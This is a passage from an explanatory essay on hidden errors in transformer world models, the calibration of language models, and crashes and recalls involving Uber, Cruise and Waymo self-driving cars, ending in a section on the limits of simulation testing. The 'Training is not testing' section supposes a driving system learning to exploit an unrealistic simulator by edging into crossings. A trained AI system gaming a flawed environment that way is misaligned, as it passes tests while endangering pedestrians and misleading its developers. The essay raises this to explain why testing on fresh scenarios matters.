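When one turn in a hundred was a detour, almost a third of the shortest-path network's routes failed. The other network did much better, presumably because it had trained on rides that went the wrong way. But it was also larger and had trained on about thirty times as many rides, so the table alone doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

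Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a coherent map inside the random-walk network. For the previous two years, the earlier results had looked like good evidence that such networks had none. From the network's internal activity, the researchers could identify which intersection the taxi was at with at least 90 per cent accuracy for 99.6 per cent of intersections, and could recover where most of the streets led. To check that the network used this information, they changed its internal representation of the taxi's position to a different intersection next to the destination. The network then chose the correct turn for the false position in 93 per cent of 200 test scenes, compared with none without the edit.

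The network erred because it lost track of where the taxi was. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns of activity, and when the signal for the true position gets weak, the pattern for another intersection can become the strongest. The network then picks a turn that would be legal at that other intersection, and drives the taxi through a building. Beckmann and colleagues write that interference can make the model apply "its correct representations of the environment to the wrong situation". The example shows the distinction between a world model and a situation assessment in a network small enough to inspect.

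They also ran something close to the test for a misjudgement by correcting the network's estimate of the taxi's position. When they strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of rides with no illegal turn rose from 91.5 to 97.3 per cent. The faults were most common when the taxi had made at least 60 moves and was still at least 20 moves from its goal. Those conditions held in 0.1 per cent of the states in ordinary rides and 5.4 per cent of those in the stress test, so distribution shift also contributed.

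Many of the network's errors did no harm. It tends to store intersections with the same legal turns close together, so the intersections it confuses usually allow the same turns, and it often recovers its place a few moves later. Similarly, mistaking a child near a road for a short adult should be much safer than mistaking her for a bin, because adults can also step into the road.

The shortest-path networks did lack a good map. In the smaller one, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the taxi's position at only 12.7 per cent of intersections. Vafa and colleagues were therefore right about those networks, and right that near-perfect prediction doesn't guarantee a sound world model. But poor behaviour doesn't prove that the map is bad, and the two problems have different remedies. A bad map calls for different training data. If the network has a good map and keeps losing track of its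 position, it needs a steadier signal of where it is.

### Planets and chess

A model can learn to predict planetary orbits without learning the law that produces them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force depends on the two masses and the distance between them. The search gave a different formula for each of five samples. One left out distance and made the force depend on the cosine of a cosine of a mass.

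Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed that this failure was avoidable. The original network used 7,000 bins for each coordinate and initially treated neighbouring bins as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn that they were close together in space. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training to keep small errors from accumulating. A network given a long stretch of the orbit then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they restricted its input to the immediate past, it developed an internal representation of forces. Their changes are simple and fairly general, but they made them knowing which law they hoped to find, and nobody has such a law for what children do near roads.

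Chess has exact rules, so it is a good place to look for rare errors. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 transformers on records of games. Those trained on the most data made legal moves between 99.75 and 99.98 per cent of the time on their test sets. The researchers then tested the networks against an opponent that played only legal moves but chose those most likely to provoke an illegal reply. The opponent provoked illegal moves from every network, and did so in nearly every game against most of them.

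The networks trained on large collections of real games looked much safer until the researchers changed the openings. One had learned from 16 million human games. The opponent forced it into an illegal move in just under 40 per cent of games that began with openings from its training data, and in 86 per cent of those that began with 60 random but legal moves. The network had seemed to know the rules partly because people play sensible chess, which rarely produces strange boards. No opponent is hunting for a car's weaknesses on the street, so the 40 per cent figure overstates the everyday danger. The higher failure rate after unfamiliar openings is more worrying for a car, since strange situations turn up on roads without anybody arranging them.

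### Knowing when an answer is a guess

A system that makes errors like these might still be safe if it could tell when it was likely to be wrong. Researchers have mostly tested this ability in language models, by asking a question and then asking how sure the model is of its answer.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Some of the questions were unanswerable without having been there, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They scored the answers with the Brier score,

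$$B = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

where *p* is the stated probability of being right and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Being certain and wrong costs 1, and guessing among four options while admitting to 25 per cent confidence gives 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, about level with the one human volunteer, who had a minute per question and scored 0.105. Five of the models did worse than the honest guesser. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so it can't isolate either, but a model that loses to honest guessing has a real problem with confidence.

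Models differ just as widely in other tests. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) compares 12 models on chemistry questions. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 83.8 per cent of the time, and its average confidence was the same. Many others, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, averaged 99 or 100 per cent confidence but were right only 56 to 72 per cent of the time. If these models had been set to ask a person for help whenever their confidence fell below 90 per cent, they would hardly ever have asked. Gemini 3.1 Pro did very well in one of these tests and badly in the other, so good calibration on one kind of question may not carry over to another.

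Errors made with high confidence also do the most damage, because people and software stop checking when confidence is high. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that most models badly overestimated their reliability when they were most confident. GPT-5.2 was an exception. At its highest confidence level, its stated confidence and its accuracy differed by less than one percentage point, though at another level they differed by 50 points.

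Newer models also vary in how well their confidence matches their accuracy. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six of them on reading charts and on answering financial questions from a folder of documents, though one could not take the chart quiz. On the charts, Claude Fable 5 was underconfident, stating 89 per cent confidence on average and getting 97 per cent right. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence nearly matched its accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was overconfident, stating 98 per cent confidence and getting 84 per cent right.

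With only the relevant documents in the folder, the models got 83 to 89 per cent of the financial questions right. When Sánchez added irrelevant ones, they got 68 to 81 per cent right. The folder still held the evidence, but the models had to find it. The test included only 41 financial questions, and Sánchez, who works for a company, admits that several of his conclusions depend on how he graded the answers.

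These figures show that good calibration is achievable and that a highly accurate system isn't automatically well calibrated. They don't apply directly to cars, because a model's stated 90 per cent confidence in a quiz answer differs from the probability that a driving system assigns to a child's next step.

### Will more capable systems grow out of it?

Much of the evidence suggests that more capable systems will make fewer of these errors. More data made Balogh and Jelasity's chess networks harder to trick, whatever the type of game or method of training. In ffrench-Constant and colleagues' test, the larger model of a given generation was consistently better calibrated than the smaller one, although the worst calibrated of the 15 models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was also one of Google's newest. *From Word to World* (2025) found that language models trained on records of which action led to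 which result predicted the next state correctly 99 and 98 per cent of the time in two structured environments. On a more open-ended simulated shopping site, the accuracy of models that had seen only a few examples levelled off in the mid-50s.

Making a network larger helps less with some faults than with others. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that adding layers to the taxi network improved it substantially, while widening them did almost nothing. Beckmann and colleagues found that a narrower network with the same number of layers lost track of its position a third as often as the larger one.

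Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, give the clearest example of a fault that scaling did not solve. They built small artificial worlds in which one rule connects many facts, such as that a step left undoes a step right. A network that has seen a step left from B to A should be able to work out that a step right from A leads to B. Networks trained in the usual way, by predicting each next state, did no better than chance, and neither larger networks nor more computing power fixed this. Hiding the intermediate states during training, so that the network had to combine the steps internally, raised accuracy to at least 93 per cent. Even then, until the researchers trained on longer sequences, accuracy was 49 per cent on facts that took two rounds of inference, compared with 95 per cent for one round.

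Perception can also lag far behind reasoning. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) describes a test of 85 visual problems, including counting faces and counting connected shapes. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent. The best of six frontier models, GPT-5.5, got 10.6 per cent, and Claude Fable 5, which is very strong at reasoning and programming, got 3.5 per cent. Models improve quickly, so these scores may not last. They also don't show how well a car sees, because a driving system has specialised sensors and training. But they are a reason not to assume that a system which reasons very well about a scene has seen it properly. In an earlier comparison, *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025), 517 people and five frontier reasoning models explored small unfamiliar worlds and then answered questions about how those worlds worked, and the people did better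 in every world.

A more capable system can't make a car see through a van if its sensors can't, but it can work out that the van is blocking its view, keep its estimate at 0.02 and slow down. The strongest version of the objection is therefore that a capable system doesn't need to be right about every child, because it will know when it can't tell. That hope is reasonable, and the calibration results show that some models can partly do this. But the system has to recognise that its view is incomplete, and a car that mistakes a crouching child for a bin has no sign that it has missed anything.

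Total errors can also rise even as errors per mile fall. If cars become ten times less likely per mile to misread a child, and people respond by driving them a hundred times as far, the cars will misread ten times as many children. That could still be a great improvement if human drivers would have misread more children over the same distance.

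## What has happened when self-driving cars met children and other people on the road?

Self-driving cars have injured people, and in one case killed someone, after misjudging what was in front of them. The best-documented case is the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night when a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber hit her at 39 mph. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds earlier. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, reconstructed those seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

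### Five and a half seconds in Tempe

Uber's software sorted each object into a category (vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other") and used the category to predict where the object would go. For instance, it normally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue in that lane. The software also used the object's earlier positions but discarded them whenever the category changed.

| Seconds before impact | Category | Predicted path |
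|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | stays still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stays still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between staying still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stays still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | other | stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | along the car's own lane, in its path |

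Throughout this time, Herzberg was walking across the road from the car's left to its right. After most changes of category, the software had only one position for her and couldn't calculate her speed, so it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a category lasted a little longer, the software combined her few recorded positions with the usual destination of a vehicle or bicycle, and predicted that she would travel up the next lane, parallel to the car. Neither prediction put her in front of the car. The software planned 1.5 seconds before impact to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

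The sensors reported no faults, so the failure was in how the system assessed the situation. The system also lacked some general knowledge, because its designers had made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk. The software could sometimes predict such a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, so steadily classifying her as a pedestrian might have been enough to make up for this gap, but it never classified her as one. Unfamiliar surroundings can't explain the error, because Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times.

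If the car had predicted her path correctly even 2.6 seconds before impact, it would probably have saved her life with the same goals and the same brakes. The recorded speeds put the car about 50 metres from the point of impact at that moment. Uber limited its automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and also limited how quickly the braking could build up, but stopping within those limits would have taken only about 42 metres. The car's failure was therefore a misjudgement in the sense used here.

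A second fault delayed the braking. The software finally predicted a collision 1.2 seconds before impact, with about 22 metres left, but it held off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the human operator a chance to take over. The Tempe police calculated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that surface, and at that rate it needed about 21 metres to stop. Full braking might just have avoided the crash if the brakes had responded instantly, and with a short delay it would still have made the impact much slower.

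Uber built in this delay because it worried that false alarms could make a car brake violently for no reason. It also decided that the software should not brake hard just to soften a crash it could no longer avoid. When the one-second delay ended, the car could no longer avoid hitting Herzberg, so the software sounded an alarm and planned a gentle slowdown. Uber's engineers had chosen how to weigh needless emergency stops against missed ones long before she stepped into the road.

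The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator looking at her phone instead of the road, rather than either fault. It listed Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. The operator was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Fortune (2019) reports that less than five months before the crash, Uber had cut its crews from two people to one. The software did not warn the operator when it began its one-second wait, although the design relied on her during that second.

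The car, a Volvo, also came with a simpler automatic emergency braking system. Uber had switched it off because Uber's own radar used the same frequencies and the brakes could not choose between commands from the two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided hitting her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real results might have been worse, but it suggests that the simpler system could have prevented much of the harm.

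After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and to brake hard to soften an unavoidable collision. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have recognised Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before impact. This was Uber's own assessment, but it fits the timeline, since the car had been detecting her for more than a second by then.

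### Pulling over after the wrong kind of crash

In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who ended up in the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her as well and stopped. Its software wrongly classed this as a collision from the side, so it tried to pull over out of traffic, which is usually a cautious thing to do after a collision. The woman was under the car, and it dragged her about 20 feet before stopping again.

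A self-driving car should move out of traffic after a minor side collision, but stay still if someone is underneath it. Cruise's software chose between these actions using an estimate of what had just happened, and the estimate was wrong. With a correct estimate, the car would presumably have stayed still. The case casts doubt on the idea that a cautious fallback can make up for poor situation assessment, because the car has to assess the situation to know which action is cautious.

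A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2024) calls the shorthand "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" as incomplete as Cruise's first public statement. The objection is fair, since the first driver set off the sequence. But after the first impact, Cruise's software made the separate decision to pull over.

Outsiders had trouble learning about that decision. An outside investigation of the company's conduct, quoted in Luu's notes, found that Cruise's leaders were fixated on correcting the story that their car had caused the accident. They told officials and the media about the other car, a Nissan, and left out other important facts. Michigan Public (2023) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it received the full video only after asking for it, ten days after Cruise claimed to have provided it. Someone who saw video of only the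 first collision could not have known that the software had misclassified it.

Cruise then recalled and grounded its fleet of nearly 1,000 cars. Michigan Public also cites a New York Times report that remote workers had to help the cars every 2.5 to 5 miles. Such help does not prevent errors in situations that the software fails to flag as uncertain.

### Are children harder for a car to recognise?

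In November 2023, The Intercept reported on internal Cruise documents about its self-driving cars and children. Jalopnik's *Cruise Knew Its Robotaxis Struggled To Detect Children* reproduces some of the main passages. Cruise's cars had encountered few children, so its staff had little data for estimating the risk. The company also lacked a precise classifier for small road users. In one test, a car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still hit it at 28 mph. Cruise replied that protecting children was its highest safety priority.

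The lack of a classifier matters even if the cars usually detect that something is there. A child is more likely than an adult to run into the road without looking, so a car that detects a small person but treats her as an adult may leave too little room for a sudden movement. The car had also detected the dummy, so something went wrong later, perhaps in predicting the car's own path or in choosing how much room to leave.

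In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2024), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors on thousands of street photographs and found that the proportion of undetected children was about 20 per cent higher than that of adults. Part of the gap is probably due to children taking up fewer pixels at a given distance. A detector trained mostly on adults would also have had fewer examples of children to learn from.

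Unlike a detector working on a single photograph, a complete driving system can combine cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and follow an object over time. A child missed in one frame may show up clearly in the next. The comparison therefore supports a concern about training data but doesn't measure how likely a particular robotaxi is to miss a child. Cruise's documents are more direct evidence about complete driving systems, although they describe the cars of a company that no longer had a fleet on the road by the end of 2023.

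In 2015, Google was already teaching its self-driving prototypes to recognise children, even in Halloween costumes, and to drive more cautiously around them (Korosec, 2015, *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids*). This caution depends on recognising the child, but a car can also slow down where children are likely to appear, before it has detected any. A more recent crash raises the question of whether the car involved had slowed down enough in such a place.

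### Seventeen miles an hour by a school

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a driverless car run by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, hit a nine-year-old near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned into a side street, where five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. According to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), the child got out of the fifth car and hurried across the road between it and the large SUV ahead of it.

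Waymo said its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV. In a post quoted by Boing Boing, the company said the car braked hard from about 17 mph and hit her at 6 mph. Axios' *Feds investigating after Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school* (2026) reports that, according to Santa Monica police, she was outside a crosswalk and away from the crossing guard. She walked to the pavement and reported minor injuries.

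Sensing and braking both seem to have worked here, which makes the case very different from Tempe. The decision to approach at 17 mph remains in question. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator that oversees vehicle recalls, opened an inquiry five days later. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency asks whether the car exercised "appropriate caution", given the nearby school, the time of day and the young pedestrians around.

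A short calculation shows how much the approach speed mattered. If a car brakes at a constant rate *a* over a distance *d*, its starting speed *v*₀ and its speed at impact are related by

$$v_{\text{impact}}^2 = v_0^2 - 2ad$$

The Waymo car slowed from 17 mph to 6 mph before it hit the child, which reduced the square of its speed by 17² − 6² = 253. With the same braking over the same distance, a car that started at or below √253, or about 15.9 mph, would have stopped before hitting her. That is little more than 1 mph slower than the Waymo car was going.

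This calculation assumes that the slower car would have been in the same place when the child appeared, and would have braked equally hard over the same distance. But a slower car covers less ground before its brakes take hold, which leaves more distance for braking. Waymo puts the impact speed at just under 6 mph, so the drop in squared speed was slightly more than 253. Both corrections raise the threshold slightly, so 15.9 mph is a cautious estimate. The calculation doesn't cover a car that drove more slowly along the whole street, because that car would have reached the queue later.

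The speed limit at the point of impact was 25 mph, but a 15-mph zone had ended only about 40 feet earlier. A car still travelling at 15 mph would have stopped after using about 89 per cent of the available braking distance. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't include the car's speed inside the zone. A car that left the zone at exactly 15 mph could easily have reached 17 mph in the next second or so, so the recorded speed doesn't show that the car broke the limit.

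Waymo defended its car by citing its model of a fully attentive human driver, which predicts an impact at about 14 mph in the same situation. Santa Monica Next's *Waymo Robotaxi Strikes Child Near Santa Monica Elementary School* (2026) describes this as internal modelling, while Waymo calls the model peer-reviewed. In an earlier post, Waymo (2022) described a published method for estimating how quickly an attentive driver responds to an imminent crash, but peer review of a method doesn't check how it is applied to a particular crash.

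The 14-mph figure is plausible. If both braked at 0.8 g, a typical rate for hard braking on a dry road, the Waymo car braked over about 3.2 metres, and a human slowing from 17 to 14 mph would have braked over about 1.2 metres. A car travelling at 17 mph covers the 2-metre difference in about a quarter of a second. It would not be surprising if a computer reacted that much faster than an attentive person.

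But Waymo's model assumes the human driver is already doing 17 mph when the child appears, so it doesn't address NHTSA's question of what the driver should have done before that. With the same slower reaction, a human approaching at 11 or 12 mph would have hit the child at about 6 mph. Some drivers pass a school queue that slowly, though many do not.

Whether this was a misjudgement depends on facts that neither agency has published. The SUV hid the child, much as the parked van did in the earlier example. The car misjudged the situation if a better estimate of the chance that someone would step out of that queue would have made it slow down. If not, any fault lay in how it weighed a few seconds' delay against a child's safety.

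NHTSA wrote that the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB, which had video, described a line of cars waiting at a stop sign. The difference matters because children are likely to be getting out of cars that are queuing outside a school at drop-off time. The NTSB's account is preliminary and assigns no cause.

### Stopping for the bus, then driving on

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop sign, because children may be crossing the road. During 2025, Waymo's self-driving cars repeatedly drove past such buses. Atlanta's school district reported six cases between May and November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). The district in Austin, Texas, counted 19. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving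 cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that in one of the Austin cases, a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. No one was hurt in any of these cases.

In December 2025, Waymo filed a recall over how its cars behaved around school buses. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form on which Waymo described the defect, reports that cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus moved off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop sign was still out. Waymo had designed its cars not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's explanation that the software, while yielding to a bus, could conclude that the car was in the bus's way and should drive on to clear the road.

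So the car recognised the bus and stopped for it correctly, but then misjudged that it was holding the bus up. A stationary bus with its stop sign out is waiting for children, and a car standing behind it isn't in its way. The car's aim of not obstructing buses helped to cause the mistake, though the same aim would have kept it where it was if it had judged the situation correctly.

The rule was also faulty because the car should have waited even if it really had been in the way of the bus. Waiting would have delayed the bus a little, whereas a car that passes a school bus could hit a child. A stronger instruction never to pass an active school bus would have prevented the violation despite the wrong estimate.

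Waymo completed a software update on 17 November 2025, shortly before it filed the recall of just over 3,000 vehicles. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Waymo declined Austin schools' request to suspend service around school hours. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, asks what evidence should make a company suspend service when its cars keep breaking a traffic law, and points out that Waymo could have put safety drivers in the cars instead.

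The violations continued. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car passed the bus with its stop arms still out, according to the NTSB. Stopping and referring an uncertain case to a person is what a cautious design should do, but here the person was wrong. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, at least two of them ordinary passenger cars, so human drivers at the scene either made the same mistake or ignored the signals.

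This is hard to blame on the car's software alone, because a system designed to rely on a remote worker will also act on the worker's mistakes. Waymo could have a second worker check the answer, or program the car not to pass while its cameras still show an extended stop arm. The second measure would have prevented this violation only if the software could detect the arm reliably, and its question to the worker suggests that it was uncertain.

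Audacy reports a further bus incident in Austin on 25 March. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked. NHTSA (2026) wrote that most incidents identified in its first inquiry had happened after the November 2025 update. The query covers 2,895 vehicles and will look for the causes of the later incidents. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that Waymo told Reuters it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March.

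The update didn't cure the problem, but it may have reduced it. The recall covered software that Waymo released from 20 August 2025 onwards. The update came 89 days after that date and about 134 days before the end of March 2026. If the fault had continued at the same daily rate, about 60 per cent of the incidents would have come after the update. A majority after the update could therefore mean that it did nothing or that it helped somewhat. To tell which, NHTSA would need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each period, and whether schools had become more diligent about reporting violations.

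There may also have been more than one fault. Atlanta's count of cases began in May, but the recalled software was not released until 20 August, so any earlier cases must have had another cause. The January incident also differed from the fault in the recall, because the car sent a query about the bus's signals and acted on a wrong answer. Even a complete fix for the recall fault, an error in judging whether the car was in the way, might not prevent such cases.

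Waymo has had trouble with other unusual road conditions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers cars that, on faster roads, could slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. As with the buses, the cars could detect the hazard and still respond wrongly. Audacy reports that the NTSB was also reviewing incidents in which a Waymo car drove the wrong way on a university campus and others passed lowered railway crossing arms. The Albanian news site Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026) mentions another recall, in June 2026, over cars entering closed roadworks.

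### Are the cars still safer than people?

In early 2026 Waymo reported that its cars had 81 per cent fewer crashes with any injury than its benchmark for human drivers over the same distance, and 90 per cent fewer with a serious injury or worse. The reduction in injury crashes ranged from 62 per cent in Los Angeles to 89 per cent in San Francisco. NPR cites a company figure of 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

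These numbers come from Waymo, but they have some outside support. Waymo's researchers published a comparison with human drivers in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention*. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries or worse, and 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections. NPR reports that separate analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI also support the claim that the cars are safer than human drivers.

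The serious-injury figures are the least certain because such crashes are rare, and Waymo cautions that its result rests on a small number of events. In Waymo's early 2026 figures, serious-injury crashes in Los Angeles and Austin were 100 per cent below the human benchmark, meaning that none had occurred so far. One such crash could change those percentages considerably but would barely change the overall reduction in injuries.

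Choosing a fair human benchmark is also difficult, because some miles are much more dangerous than others. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles in a city centre late at night and one at other times. Drivers who do a tenth of their driving in the city centre late at night would average 1.3, but the fair benchmark for a robotaxi fleet that does half its driving there at that time would be 2.5. If the fleet also had 1.3 crashes per million miles, it would look no better than the average driver, despite crashing about half as often as people would on the same trips. Comparing a fleet that avoided difficult roads with the average driver would unfairly favour the fleet.

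Waymo has tried to correct for this in two further studies on the time and place of driving, both accepted by the same journal. Another difficulty, raised in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Gets Scientific* (2026), is that the fairest comparison would be with newer cars that have modern driver assistance. Those cars may have automatic braking like the Volvo system that Uber switched off, so Waymo's advantage over them is probably smaller than its advantage over the average car, though it would have to be far smaller for an 81 per cent reduction to disappear.

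The crash rates are good evidence that replacing an average human driver with a Waymo car reduces injuries, but much weaker evidence about how well the cars judge situations involving children. The pedestrian figure covers people of all ages, and Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, including those where another driver runs into the back of a stationary robotaxi. The violations involving school buses don't appear in the injury rates because nobody was hurt.

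Uber's record before the fatal crash in Tempe shows how a specific weakness can go unnoticed in incident totals. From September 2016 until that crash, its test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. In two, the test car hit a bent bollard or a parked car. In the remaining two, the only ones involving pedestrians, the pedestrians vandalised a stopped test car.

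## What does training in simulation guarantee, and what does it leave open?

Training a self-driving car in simulation doesn't by itself guarantee anything about how it will drive on a real street. Testing it in simulation can support a precise guarantee, but only for the kinds of situations the simulator produces, in the same proportions. If a car fails in none of a million simulated encounters with children, its developers can be confident that its failure rate in such encounters is below about three in a million. But if the simulator contains no snowsuits, they learn very little about how the car would respond to a child wearing one.

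Developers still have good reason to use simulators. Before Elaine Herzberg's death, Uber could have sent thousands of simulated people pushing bicycles across the same road at night without endangering anyone.

### How a simulated street works

A driving simulator tracks where everything is, calculates what the car's sensors would register, and passes the result to the driving software. The software responds with steering and braking commands. The simulator then moves the car and other road users and starts again, many times for each second of driving.

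Simulators differ mainly in where the street and its people come from. The simplest ones replay a recording of a real drive to a new version of the software. Everything in the recording happened, but the people in it can't react. If the new version brakes for a child two seconds earlier than the original car did, the recorded cyclist behind will ride straight into the simulated car. The European Union's rules for driverless vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, call this open-loop testing. In closed-loop testing, the simulated road users respond to what the car does.

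Engineers can also script a scene, such as a child stepping out from behind a parked van 1.5 seconds before the car arrives. They can turn one script into thousands of tests by changing the timing and the light, but every test is a variation on something an engineer thought of. Other simulators control each driver and pedestrian with a set of rules or a model trained on recorded traffic, so encounters arise without anyone scripting them.

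What a simulation can test also depends on the form of its input. A simple simulator gives the software a finished list of objects, such as a child one metre from the road. This tests how the car predicts and plans, but not whether it would mistake the child for a litter bin. To test that, the simulator has to produce camera images and lidar readings, either with computer graphics or by reconstructing a real street from recordings. According to Waymo (2026), reconstructions break down visually when the simulated car strays too far from the original route, because the recording lacks the necessary views.

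In February 2026 Waymo announced the Waymo World Model, a simulator that generates its own images and lidar readings. The company adapted it from Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system trained on a very large collection of videos to generate interactive scenes. An engineer can change the weather with a written instruction, place road users by hand, or start from a real drive and see what would have happened if the car had not yielded. Waymo's demonstrations include a tornado, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a Tyrannosaurus. The system can also turn ordinary dashcam footage into the sensor data a Waymo car would have received at the same spot.

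This kind of simulator can cover situations that none of Waymo's cars has encountered, which addresses the most serious weakness of simulated tests. But it relies on a learned world model, which can be wrong about physics or, less noticeably, about how children behave. Waymo calls its simulations "hyper-realistic", but its announcement includes no measurement of how closely the car's behaviour in them matches its behaviour on real streets.

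### Training is not testing

The driving software adjusts itself during training to score better in simulated runs. Developers then freeze the software and count its failures in testing. The same flaw in a simulator can make both the training and the test results unreliable.

Suppose the simulated pedestrians always step back when a car comes close. During training, the car may learn that it gets through busy crossings faster by edging forward. If its developers then test it in the same simulator, the pedestrians step back again and the car passes the test. A simulator built by another team from different data would be more likely to expose the problem.

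Even with a perfect simulator, developers would have to test the car on scenarios it had not trained on. Balogh and Jelasity's chess network, for instance, was much easier to trick into illegal moves after unfamiliar openings. Developers also need new scenarios to check their repairs. If they fix each failure and rerun the same million scenarios, the software will eventually pass them all, partly because they have fitted it to that set, and the underlying fault may remain. Waymo's cars kept driving past stopped school buses after an update meant to prevent it.

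### A million clean encounters

Suppose that developers have tested the car properly, on fresh scenarios, and it has not failed once. Let *p* be the probability that it fails in an encounter that the simulator draws at random. The chance of *n* clean encounters in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To find the largest failure rate that is still compatible with the clean record at the 95 per cent level, set that chance to 5 per cent:

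$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a system completes n encounters without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A million encounters without a failure therefore give an upper bound of about three failures per million.

The 95 per cent figure describes the test. If the failure rate were higher than 3/*n*, the car would complete the test without a failure less than 5 per cent of the time. This doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate is below 3/*n*, because that chance also depends on how safe the car seemed before the test.

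The calculation assumes that the encounters are independent, the software stays the same throughout, and the simulator registers every failure. Developers learn far less from a million runs of one crossing, with only slight changes to the green of the child's coat, than from a million separate encounters.

The rule also assumes that the encounters come from the simulator. Now suppose that one real encounter in a thousand is of a kind the simulator never produces, such as the child in the snowsuit, and that the car fails in a tenth of those. On the road, these encounters alone cause

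$$0.001 \times 0.1 = 0.0001$$

failures per encounter, or 100 per million. This is more than 30 times the bound from the simulator, and further simulated tests do nothing to reduce it.

| Clean encounters in the simulator | Upper bound on failures in the simulator, per million | Failures on the road, per million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | at least 100 |
| 1 million | 3 | at least 100 |
| 1 billion | 0.003 | at least 100 |

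With only 10,000 encounters, the bound on the failure rate happens to be high enough to cover failures in the kind of encounter missing from the simulation. As the developers run more tests, they become more confident, but the bound moves further from the true rate.

### How different is the street from the simulator?

There is a general limit on how far the real failure rate can exceed the simulated one. Write *P*(*s*) for how often situation *s* occurs on the road, *Q*(*s*) for how often it occurs in the simulator, and *f*(*s*) for the chance that the car fails in it. The total variation distance between road and simulator is half the sum of the differences in frequency:

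$$TV(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_s |P(s)-Q(s)|$$

It is 0 if the two match exactly and 1 if they have no situation in common. The difference between the failure rates is then

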